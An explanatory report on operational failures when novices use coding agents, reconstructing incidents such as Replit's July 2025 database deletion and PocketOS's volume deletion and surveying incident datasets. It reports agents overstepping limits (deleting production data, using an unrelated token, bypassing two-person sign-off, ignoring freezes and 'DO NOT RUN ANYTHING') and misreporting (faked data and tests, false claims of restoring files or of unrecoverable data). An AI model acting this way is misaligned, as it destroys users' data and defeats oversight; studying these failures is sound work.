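# Novice users and coding agents: how the two together cause operational failures

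## What coding agents do and what a novice user does not know

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and calls outside services to carry out a software task that the user describes in ordinary language. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the agent inside Replit, a website where people build apps and put them online. An ordinary chatbot can also write code, but the user has to install and run it. A coding agent can install and run the code itself, so a person who has never programmed can end up running a website with real customers' data in its database.

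A novice user working with a coding agent can lose a database. The cause may be what the agent did, what the user did not know to forbid, notice or reverse, or a combination that is hard to separate afterwards. Following one session from start to finish makes it easier to see where each could have acted differently.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a woman runs a recipe site with a few thousand members. She built it with an agent and cannot read its code. Now she wants a "like" button under each recipe. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* uses the same job as its example of a short session, in which the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the result back for the user to check. Her case is more complicated because the database must change to store the likes.

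When she starts the agent in a folder on her computer, she is deciding what it can access, though she may not notice. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can then work on the files in that folder and run any command she could type herself. If her computer keeps her logged in to the company that hosts the site, the agent can use that login. Codex starts with less access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, which limits what the agent is technically able to do, and an approval policy, which determines when it must ask for permission. By default, the sandbox keeps Codex off the network and lets it write only inside the working folder.

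Then she tells the agent to add a like button to every recipe. The agent has to decide everything she left out, such as where to store the likes and whether to try the change on a copy of the site first. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, measured how people and the agent divide such decisions. An AI model read the transcripts and attributed each meaningful decision to one or the other. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Running a particular command on a live database is an execution decision, the kind people mostly left to the agent.

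Next the agent searches the project and works out a plan. She can ask to see it before anything changes, and Claude Code has a mode that stops once the plan is written. Objecting is easiest at this point, if she can tell what might be wrong with a line like "add a likes column to the recipes table and deploy".

The agent then edits the files. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before changing it, and she can go back by pressing the Esc key twice. Next, the agent uses shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system, to run the tests and prepare the change to the database. Here she may see an approval prompt, in which the agent asks her permission before it takes an action. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network connections, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Manual mode was the usual starting point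 until August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as risky. It lets the others through, so a user may finish a whole session without approving anything.

A novice user can stop the agent at any moment by pressing Esc, which cancels the running command, but she has to recognise that a command is dangerous while it is still running. In Anthropic's data, a typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average. Prompts set off about five actions in typical novice sessions and twelve in expert sessions, so novices left the agent unsupervised for shorter stretches than experts did.

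Finally, the agent logs in to the hosting company's cloud service, changes the live database and puts the new version online. The snapshots cover only files, and Anthropic warns that there is no equivalent for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. If she presses Esc twice now, this restores her files but not the database.

The agent reports that the button works and that the tests pass. The user opens the site, clicks the button and sees the count go up. This is a fair check of the button, but it doesn't check the database table that holds her members' records. If those records are missing, she can restore them only if someone set up backups before the session began.

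### The arrangements that professionals rely on

Professionals keep production, the live system and data that real users depend on, separate from staging, a copy where they try out changes, so that they don't test ideas on real customers. Replit introduced such a separation for databases after its agent deleted a customer's live data in July 2025, as Digital Watch reported in *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent works with a development database while the published app uses a production database. The settings refer to both as DATABASE_URL, whose value depends on where the code is running. Programmers expect this, but other people can't tell from a command that mentions DATABASE_URL whose data it will affect.

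Labels can also mislead. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, someone asked why a database full of real users' data now had that label. Another member replied that Replit had changed the display first and was still working on giving existing apps two databases. In the meantime, anyone who believed the label could have treated live data as disposable.

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a program act on an account, and its scope is the set of things it permits. A narrow scope limits a tool to what its job requires. Anthropic reports that when someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check blocked it. A novice choosing between the two roles would not have recognized either name.

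A database migration is a planned change to the structure of a database, such as the new column for likes, usually written as a script. The script helps keep the database consistent with the code and can be tested on a copy first. Migrations can also destroy data, because deleting a column deletes what is in it. Replit bars its agent from modifying the production database, but when the user publishes the app, the platform applies structural changes from development to production, including deleted columns and tables. The user can therefore delete a live column by publishing, perhaps without knowing that the agent dropped it in development an hour earlier. One newcomer with a live app built by the agent recognized the general danger and asked on the forum, in *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, whether the next update would overwrite the production data.

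Version control keeps a history of the code, so the user can return to the last working version after a bad edit. The usual tool is git, in which a saved state is called a "commit". Codex checks at launch whether the folder has version control. OpenAI recommends read-only mode for folders without it, and advises users in general to commit often. The history normally does not include the contents of the database.

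Backups are copies of a database's contents that survive if the original is lost or damaged. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can restore a development database to a checkpoint and a production database to a chosen moment, with seven days of history on the Core plan. On that plan, the second method cannot undo a deletion that nobody notices for eight days. Restoring a scheduled backup switches the app to the old data, so a user who restores Monday's backup on Thursday to recover ten lost records also removes three days of sign-ups from the app. Replit cautions that retrieving the newer data requires help from its support staff.

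### Who counts as a novice

Here, a novice is a user without working knowledge of the task at hand, however much they have used AI or achieved in another field. Anthropic rated expertise in a similar way, by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a novice at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert at the task of scripting a reconciliation if they know exactly which rules the script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

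The same user can be an expert in one part of a request and a novice in another. Suppose the accountant's script also writes its corrections back into the firm's live ledger. The accountant can still judge whether the figures are right, but has no basis for judging whether the script should have permission to write to the ledger, or what happens if it stops halfway.

Programming, operating live systems, and using AI agents are different kinds of experience, but people often confuse them. A founder who has launched several apps with an agent may be very good at prompting and know nothing about programming or operations. A senior programmer at a large company may never have restored a database, because another team does it. Neither looks like a beginner, but both are novices at running a migration on a live database.

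Some evidence suggests that professionals supervise agents differently outside their own field. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 developers, each with at least three years of professional experience, as they worked with agents. The nine who let the agent write code in their own domain reviewed every change carefully. Three who did so on unfamiliar tasks did not necessarily review the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's output with suspicion, and two of them refused software packages the agent tried to install. The sample is too small to settle much, but it is plausible that close review depended on knowing the domain and that a general wariness carried over to unfamiliar work.

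What those three did comes close to vibe coding, which means building software by telling an AI what is wanted and judging the result by how it runs, with little or no reading of the code. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) traces the term to a February 2025 post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who described accepting every change unread and pasting error messages back in until things worked. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines it by how people check the result, which is by watching what the program does. The term describes a way of working and implies little about skill. The vibe coders Sarkar and Drosos studied all had programming expertise, so they could open the code when they got stuck, an option the owner of the recipe site does not have.

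### What counts as an operational failure

An operational failure is unintended harm to data, service, money or security during ordinary use, with no attacker involved. If a stranger hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, that is an attack. Code that is merely hard to maintain becomes an operational failure only when it does damage, for instance by running up a cloud bill overnight. Some cases involve both a failure and an attack. If an app leaves its members' addresses open to anyone, that is already an operational failure, and if a thief later copies them, that is also an attack.

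The harm agents cause varies widely in severity. In a review of flagged sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0, a fully reversible local action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. The company separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to set aside harm that users had requested. This works less well for novices, because they can explicitly request a harmful action without realizing it. The recipe site's owner might write "delete the old test accounts" when the agent classes some of her real members as test accounts.

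### How many non-programmers build with agents

The best recent figures on who uses coding agents come from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (June 2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% were knowledge workers outside software development, such as product managers, designers and researchers, and just over 5% used it for personal projects. In any week, 46% of the knowledge workers had Codex write code, and 47% used it for what OpenAI classes as engineering operations. So roughly 460,000 of these knowledge workers used Codex to write code each week, though some designers and researchers can program.

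The number of non-developers using Codex has grown very fast from a small base. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, it rose 137-fold on individual accounts and 189-fold on organizational ones, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). These figures rely on the method in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which sorts users by the kind of request they made most often over 30 days. A florist who spends a month building an online shop with Codex therefore counts as a developer, and an engineer who mostly drafts memos does not. In a small sample of employees, the labels matched job titles over 90% of the time for engineers and for sales staff, but a salesperson who drafts emails is easier to classify than the florist. The non-developer figures probably leave out many of the novices who build the most.

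People also increasingly use coding agents for work close to live systems. In Anthropic's data, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to operating software, such as deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. These figures cover users of every skill level.

### Where the risk might sit

Suppose the agent, while making the like button change to the recipe site, ran a command that wiped the members' table. The owner had no backup and did not know she needed one. A database administrator might have stopped the command, and the owner might have lost nothing if the agent had been able to reach only a copy of the database.

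The risk of loss could lie in the agent, the user, the pair (one user and one agent working on a task together) or the configuration (the agent's access, the approval steps, the environment and the means of recovery). If it lay in the agent, the agent's rate of destructive commands would predict losses whoever was using it. If it lay in the user, she would keep having losses when she switched products. If it lay in the pair, neither the agent's record nor the user's would be enough to predict losses, because an agent that is safe with one person could be dangerous with another. If it lay mainly in the configuration, removing the agent's access to production or adding a backup would prevent more losses than replacing either the agent or the user.

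## Public incidents reconstructed step by step

The recipe site owner is fictional, but several people have lost live data in similar ways. Most of the evidence comes from users who posted while still angry and from companies with an interest in defending their products. Users and companies usually agree on what the agent did but disagree about what should have stopped it.

### Replit and Jason Lemkin, July 2025

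Jason Lemkin invests in startups and runs SaaStr, a community and events business for people who sell software by subscription. Press reports give very different impressions of how much he knew about programming. Fortune called the episode a software engineer's experiment, while TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* called him a venture capital investor. The second description fits his own writing much better, since he says in SaaStr's *What They Don't Tell You About AI-Assisted Development* that he built more than ten applications without writing a line of traditional code. He was also new to Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he blogged about his first day with it on July 12, less than a week before he announced the loss.

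Still, he knew more than most beginners. He imposed a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and he wanted unit tests, small automatic checks on single parts of a program. He had picked up these professional habits and their names, but he knew much less about how Replit stored his data and how he could get it back.

SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* recounts that he wanted an app to match founders with executives, using SaaStr's contacts. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he later called it a demo app, although the data in it was real. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that he did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell what he asked for in the session that ended in the deletion.

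At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, so an agent that could test Lemkin's app could also wipe its live data. Lemkin never decided to give the agent access to production. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* calls the shared database the biggest problem. SaaStr says its own mistake was never imagining that preview, testing and production all used the same database.

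Lemkin's restrictions were all written instructions, and they did not stop the database from accepting the agent's commands. A file called replit.md contained instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr also counts eleven warnings in capital letters to respect the freeze. The Register took the same figure from a video in which Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented 4,000 people to fill a database, so some of the eleven warnings may have been about fake data.

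On July 17, the day before the loss came to light, Lemkin posted that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test. At some point after that, the agent ran the command npm run db:push. Scripts with that name usually change a database's structure to match the code and, like migrations, can destroy data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that, according to the agent, the loss covered records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

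In the screenshots that heise quotes, the agent wrote that it ran the command "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". News reports focused on the panic, but the screenshots don't show why the database appeared empty. If it already looked empty before the command ran, either a query had failed or something had removed the data earlier.

Lemkin had no alarm to alert him that the database was gone. He suspected it when he returned to the project on the ninth day and asked the agent, which confirmed the loss and listed what it had done.

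The agent's account of what it did was unreliable, even where it blamed itself. Fortune quotes it as saying it destroyed "months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had been building for only nine days. Later retellings added more errors. SaaStr's guide presents its version of the message as exact, but that version opens with "JFC", an exclamation Lemkin himself had used on X about the rollback. The screenshots are better evidence than the guide of what the agent wrote, but neither is good evidence of why it acted.

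The most consequential thing the agent told Lemkin was that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. It said this with complete confidence, and he believed it at first. On July 19 he reported that the rollback had worked. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation.

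The Stack was unsympathetic, noting that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. The criticism is fair, but the same passage described rollback as affecting the "development environment", which would not have reassured someone who thought he had lost a production database. An experienced operator would probably have tried the rollback anyway before believing anyone who said it couldn't work.

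heise reports that the episode cost Lemkin around 100 hours of working time. SaaStr uses the same figure for the time he had put in before the deletion, so it probably measures what was at stake more than what he lost once the data came back.

Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known more about AI, the same things would have happened, but he would have challenged the agent when it told him about the database. His account implies that knowing more about AI would have shortened the crisis but not prevented the deletion, which seems right. Knowing more about databases might have helped more, since someone who asked on the first day which database the preview used could have kept the real contacts out of it.

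### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental companies, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on April 25, 2026, the day after the company lost production data. Crane does not describe his training, but he was not a beginner at running a software business. His company had customers who had been with it for five years, kept a staging environment separate from production and had written safety rules for its agent.

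The company used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had set it to run Claude Opus 4.6. Crane stresses that this was Anthropic's flagship model at the time, to preempt the objection that he should have paid for a better one. Lemkin, by contrast, had apparently switched from Opus 4 to the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 because of cost and performance. The task was routine and confined to staging, and nobody asked the agent to delete anything.

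The agent then ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane's team had created that token to add and remove web domains. He writes that they did not know it could also delete storage, that Railway did not warn them of this when they created it, and that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Railway disputes the last claim. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. The fourth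 is a login system for outside apps with more detailed permissions. PocketOS had the broadest kind of token. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed.

Both can be partly right. A token limited to the staging environment would presumably have kept the agent away from production. But the three tokens on Railway's list differ in where they work, not in what they can do there, so Crane had reason to complain that he couldn't get one for domains only. A professional who had used Railway for years might have known this, but one who had used other hosts might reasonably have assumed that a token made for domains would work only on domains.

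The deletion also took effect immediately, because the agent used an older programming interface. If Crane had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, he would have had 48 hours to change his mind. Abdelwahab explains that the interface had always carried out a request as soon as a program presented its token, because developers' scripts for automatic jobs rely on that behavior.

Crane does not say whether Cursor showed an approval prompt before the command ran. *Empty Pockets*, a sardonic column on the software-blunder site The Daily WTF, argues that Cursor asks a human to approve every action through an outside company's connector unless the user has allowlisted that connector, and that teams like PocketOS turn this protection off. That argument doesn't quite fit the command Crane published, which is an ordinary shell command that contacted Railway directly, without a connector.

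Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. He then discovered that the backups were apparently gone too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane had missed the warning or had not taken it in. He restored the latest copy he could find, which was three months old.

The harm spread beyond the users of Cursor and Railway. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The billing system kept charging some of the newest clients even though they no longer had accounts with PocketOS.

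Railway restored the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes both Crane and Cooper as saying the restoration took 30 minutes from when they connected. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Summaries based on Crane's first post are therefore out of date. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still records significant data loss, which was true for the rental firms that weekend until Railway restored the data.

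PocketOS recovered using a backup that its founder did not know he had and could not restore himself. By the time ABC News covered the case, his post had more than 6.8 million views. A user whose post few people read might have waited much longer for help restoring the data.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane emphasized this answer and treats it as the agent's testimony. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* objects that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding consequences. The Daily WTF adds that the same agent would confess to shooting President Kennedy if asked the right question.

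The text supports the sceptics. One rule the agent quoted against itself forbids destructive git commands, such as overwriting a project's history. Deleting a storage volume is worse, but it isn't a git command, so the agent admitted to breaking a rule that did not literally apply. Its statement that nobody had asked for a deletion matches Crane's account. Its explanation that it mistook the volume for a staging one is plausible, but nobody can check it from the published material.

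Crane knew how to run a software product with paying customers, but not what the token could do or where the backups were. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. He had taken several of the precautions that vendors recommend.

### Two more sudden deletions in 2026

In July 2026 a developer lost a small website's database in about ten minutes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the story from the developer's Reddit post. The site was a personal project that compared software tools. The developer was reworking the comparison pages and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content. Unlike Lemkin and Crane, this developer granted the access on purpose.

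The site used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure from the code. The agent ran Prisma's "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of that structure. The command can use a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties and then rebuilds by replaying the project's saved migrations. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

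The reset affected all 22 tables, and the site lost nearly 130 entries on tools, along with its users, reviews and likes. The rebuild then failed to recreate two tables, one for blog posts and one for access keys, even as empty tables, because the folder of migrations was out of date and did not include them.

A user who saw this command in an approval prompt would have needed to know Prisma fairly well to object. The command's name suggests a comparison, and the danger came from the address given to one of its options. Prisma evidently thought this was too much to expect agents or people to catch. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on Prisma's blog at the end of July, Will Madden (2026) announced that Prisma's next version would have no shadow database.

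The damage came to light much sooner than in Lemkin's case. The agent broke off its usual progress reports, wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then told the user that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. This honest report within minutes was useful, but the user had no complete backup. They recovered some of the data from partial backups and other sources, and still had to rebuild and refill the site.

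In the other case, in September 2026, Claude Code was repairing a program that analyses historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, it finished most of the jobs but made a mistake while rebuilding a test environment. The test folder contained Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them out of the test folder and deleted about 48,000 live working files. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*, quotes the agent's apology and gives the deletion time as just over 100 seconds.

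The user had version control, which should have made the deletion easy to undo. But git keeps its history in a folder inside the project, and the deletion damaged that folder too badly for the user to recover the history. Commenters on Reddit blamed the user for not keeping a copy on a remote service such as GitHub. SC Media UK doesn't describe the user's background, and the missing remote copy doesn't reveal much about their experience. It could have been missing because a beginner didn't know that git on one disk is not a backup, or because a professional hadn't got round to making one.

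### Harm that surfaced months later

Some failures are harder to notice than an empty database because everything keeps working. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, for a development dataset. The agent did not check the size of the dataset, the price tiers or the user's existing services. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created duplicates of other services, all without warning the user.

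The result did what the user had asked for, so nothing on the screen showed a problem. The user found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost roughly $30. The database alone accounts for $2,250, and the duplicate services presumably make up most of the rest. Al Hasan and Biswas give the case their highest severity score, which they reserve for harm that is immediate and irreversible. The harm was irreversible, but it built up over six months, and checking the spending page on any day in that period would have reduced the loss.

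The user is described as a developer, a word applied to people who report problems on GitHub in general, and may have been a programmer who had never bought cloud services. The expertise relevant to this failure is closer to purchasing than to programming. Someone who had bought cloud services before would probably have asked which tier the agent would use before it created anything, and might have set an alert for when spending passed a chosen limit.

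Lemkin's first app had a similar hidden problem, which the deletion overshadowed. In its guide, SaaStr admits that the app collected extensive user data without proper thought for security, which would have made it unfit for production even if it had worked. Lemkin had assumed that the app-building platforms came with security like that of Shopify, an online shop service where specialists handle security for every customer. He does not report that anyone stole the data. SaaStr warns that agents cut corners on security without telling the user, and that users who don't understand security won't know where.

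Such a flaw could sit in an app for as long as the app exists, because everything the user can see goes on working.

### When the user knows the work

Experienced users also have these accidents, although they sometimes catch them earlier, so inexperience is not the whole explanation.

Al Hasan and Biswas reproduce a report from September 2025 by someone using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a live service at Cloudflare, a company that runs other people's code on its network. The user told the agent only to add new code and not to modify any existing code. The agent changed a settings file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the user objected, the agent replied that it had restored the file and that git showed no differences, but the changes were still there.

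The agent had also added a software package for Amazon's storage service without checking that the package could run on Cloudflare. It could not, so the live service crashed and someone had to do an emergency rollback. The user lost hours to the repairs.

The Cloudflare user's report reads like the work of someone who knows the job, since it identifies the file, the package and the browser feature that the package needed and Cloudflare lacked. Both this user and Lemkin gave plain written orders, and in each case the agent broke them and then gave a false account of the state of the system. The Cloudflare user could check the claim that nothing had changed and knew how to read the result, whereas Lemkin had only the agent's word for about a day. The Cloudflare user's expertise exposed the false account but did not prevent the unauthorized change or the crash.

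The Kiro incident happened at Amazon, an organisation with far more safeguards than any of these users. In 2025, someone assigned Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to fix a bug. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must sign off on changes to production, and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Amazon has publicly attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI.

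The two versions differ in emphasis more than in substance. With narrower access, the agent could not have bypassed the sign-off, and a person with the same access could have made the same change. In the much smaller PocketOS incident, the agent also used authority that people had set up for another purpose. Wang and colleagues point out that the people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent, which is also true of the customers at the rental counters.

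### Which links recur, and who was a novice

In each case the agent could act directly on live data, though it gained access in different ways. Replit's design gave the agent access to production by default, PocketOS left a powerful token in a file, the owner of the comparison site deliberately connected the database, and the junctions led out of a folder that looked safe. Only the owner of the comparison site clearly knew in advance that the agent could change live data, and even that owner presumably did not expect a comparison command to empty the database.

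Written orders also failed repeatedly. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, PocketOS had project rules, and the Cloudflare user had banned changes to code. Crane mentions another case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. These cases show that users can't rely on a clear order to stop an agent. They don't show how often agents disobey, because people rarely post about the orders that agents follow.

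Recovery depended mainly on whether a copy existed out of the agent's reach. Lemkin and Crane both believed for a time that they had lost their data, but got it back because their hosting companies had kept copies. The owner of the comparison site had incomplete copies, and the stock-options project had its history on the same disk the agent was deleting from.

Lemkin is the only user here who was clearly a novice, and he was an unusual one, a well-connected businessman who knew what a unit test was. Crane was a novice at one part of the task. It is unclear how experienced the others were, because reporters tend to call whoever was using the tool a "developer". The user in one case on Crane's list sounds more ordinary. That person asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, applications and personal files. Crane describes the case in one sentence and doesn't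 say who the person was.

Publicity probably explains part of the scarcity of plain novices among famous cases. Lemkin had a large following, and the Azure and Cloudflare users knew how to file a report on GitHub. A sailing club treasurer who loses the membership list to an agent has neither advantage, and may never learn that a command caused the loss. The scarcity is therefore weak evidence that novices have fewer accidents, though these cases alone cannot support the claim that novices have more.

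The table compares the cases by the link that gave way.

| Case | How the agent reached something live | What the user or organisation relied on | How the harm came to light | What came back | Novice at the part that failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | One database served testing and production | Written freeze and warnings | User asked the agent | The data, by a rollback the agent had called impossible | Yes |
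| PocketOS, April 2026 | Token in an unrelated file | Written rules, a token "for domains", backups on the same volume | User noticed within minutes | All data, two days later, from the host's own backups | Partly: experienced founder, unaware of the token's powers |
| Comparison site, July 2026 | User connected the live database | The agent's judgment, partial backups | Agent reported it | Part of the data | Unclear |
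| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Junctions led from a test folder to live files | Git history on the same disk | Agent apologized | Not the git history | Unknown |
| Azure bill | Permission to create paid services | The agent's choice of price tier | Bill after six months | Nothing: the $2,400 was spent | Probably, as a buyer of cloud services |
| Cloudflare crash, September 2025 | Work on a live service | Written ban on modifying code | User spotted the change; the service crashed | The service, after an emergency rollback | No |
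| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | An engineer's elevated access | Two-person sign-off | Service went offline | The service, after about thirteen hours | No sign of it |

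## What incident collections and usage logs can show

Seven incidents are too few to compare novices with experts, but four research groups have collected hundreds of failures, and a fifth has published logs of ordinary coding sessions. If novices have more accidents with agents than experts do, the difference should appear in these data.

### How researchers gathered the failures

The Azure and Cloudflare cases come from a study by Al Hasan and Biswas, which began with 16,586 GitHub issues (public problem reports) about 13 AI coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three AI models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that did no operational harm, leaving 547 confirmed failures.

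Wang and colleagues, who described the Kiro outage, searched two public databases of AI incidents that draw mainly on media reports. From 3,754 records, they kept 695 in which an agent failed in its dealings with people. Many of the 695 don't involve software development, because their broad definition of an agent includes an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 am and chatbots that posed as licensed therapists. They also checked 280 of the records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all.

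The third collection is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), whose authors disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. They gathered 602 candidates from security advisories, company disclosures, court records, the press and other sources, then merged duplicates, which left 487 records. Only 184 of these involve harm to a real person or organisation. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported before anyone was harmed.

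Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt incidents to see whether they would happen again. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to search for reports and found 253 incidents. Checks against the most detailed available source confirmed 244, though 76 of those needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Of the confirmed incidents, 199 met the conditions for rebuilding, and 72 of those 199 had caused real-world harm, most often data loss (32 cases).

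The totals can't be added together, because the collections overlap. Lemkin's database, for example, appears in all of them except the GitHub one.

### What goes wrong most often

In the GitHub collection, the agent most often broke an explicit instruction, which it did in 221 of the 547 failures. It destroyed code or data in 134 and got around access limits in 100. In 89 it lost track of the state of the project or what the user had said earlier, and in 86 it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. A failure can count in more than one category. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures high or critical, and more than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software.

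Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 failure modes. The largest, with 261 incidents, is "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. They also divided the incidents into 453 low-autonomy ones, in which the user was involved in each of the agent's actions, and 242 high-autonomy ones, in which the agent took the lead. All 12 modes occur at both levels, but in the mode where a user could see the problem and had no time to stop it, 54 of the 60 incidents were at high autonomy.

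The collections differ on how much harm happens without an attacker. In ROGUE-AI, 62 of the 72 incidents in the wild (86%) had no attacker. The registry has 81 records of real harm involving generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted, and 34 of them (42%) had no attacker. Much of the gap probably comes from different inclusion rules; ROGUE-AI, for instance, groups attack campaigns described in threat reports separately.

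### What ordinary sessions look like

Incident collections leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) published logs of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code projects in *SWE-chat*. The developers had installed a tool that records their sessions and tracks whether the agent or the person wrote each line. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

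On average, agents wrote 55.3% of the lines that developers committed, but the share varied widely between sessions. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and in 25.0% it wrote none, because the developer used it for other things such as explaining code. Baumann and colleagues call the first group vibe coding. The term usually implies that the developer doesn't read the code, but their definition depends only on who wrote it, so it includes sessions in which an engineer read every line.

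Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's response to it. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Including interruptions, the figure is 50.2%. The rate of pushback was about the same in vibe coding sessions, so users in those sessions were not simply accepting whatever they got. The owner of the recipe site would probably push back less. She could report that a button doesn't work, but she couldn't correct the way the agent stores the likes unless she knew a better way.

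Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for risky patterns, before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written entirely by people and 0.15 for those written jointly. It is hard to say what caused this large difference, because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project. The risky patterns Semgrep finds also may not lead to breaches. The rate for all commits together is 0.13, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits contain a few percent of the lines at most. The human-only commits must therefore be far larger, and if some of them are big imports of harmless files, the human rate is misleadingly low.

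Failed sessions are also more likely to be missing. A log enters the dataset only if the developer commits the work, so when someone gives up and discards the work, the log is usually lost too. The researchers gave the sessions they had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100, and calculated that the average would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero. Because the logs are stored in the project's own repository, an agent that wrecks the repository, as one did in the case of the 48,000 files, could also destroy the record of how it did so.

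### No field for what the user knew

None of these five sources records whether the user had working knowledge of the task. The nearest each comes is shown below.

| Source | One entry is | Entries | Closest field to the user's expertise | Uneventful sessions included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | A confirmed failure reported on GitHub | 547 | What the user wanted done | No |
| Wang and colleagues | A publicly reported incident | 695 | The user's role at the moment of failure | No |
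| Kumar and colleagues | A registry record | 487 | Whether a person acted on the AI's output | No |
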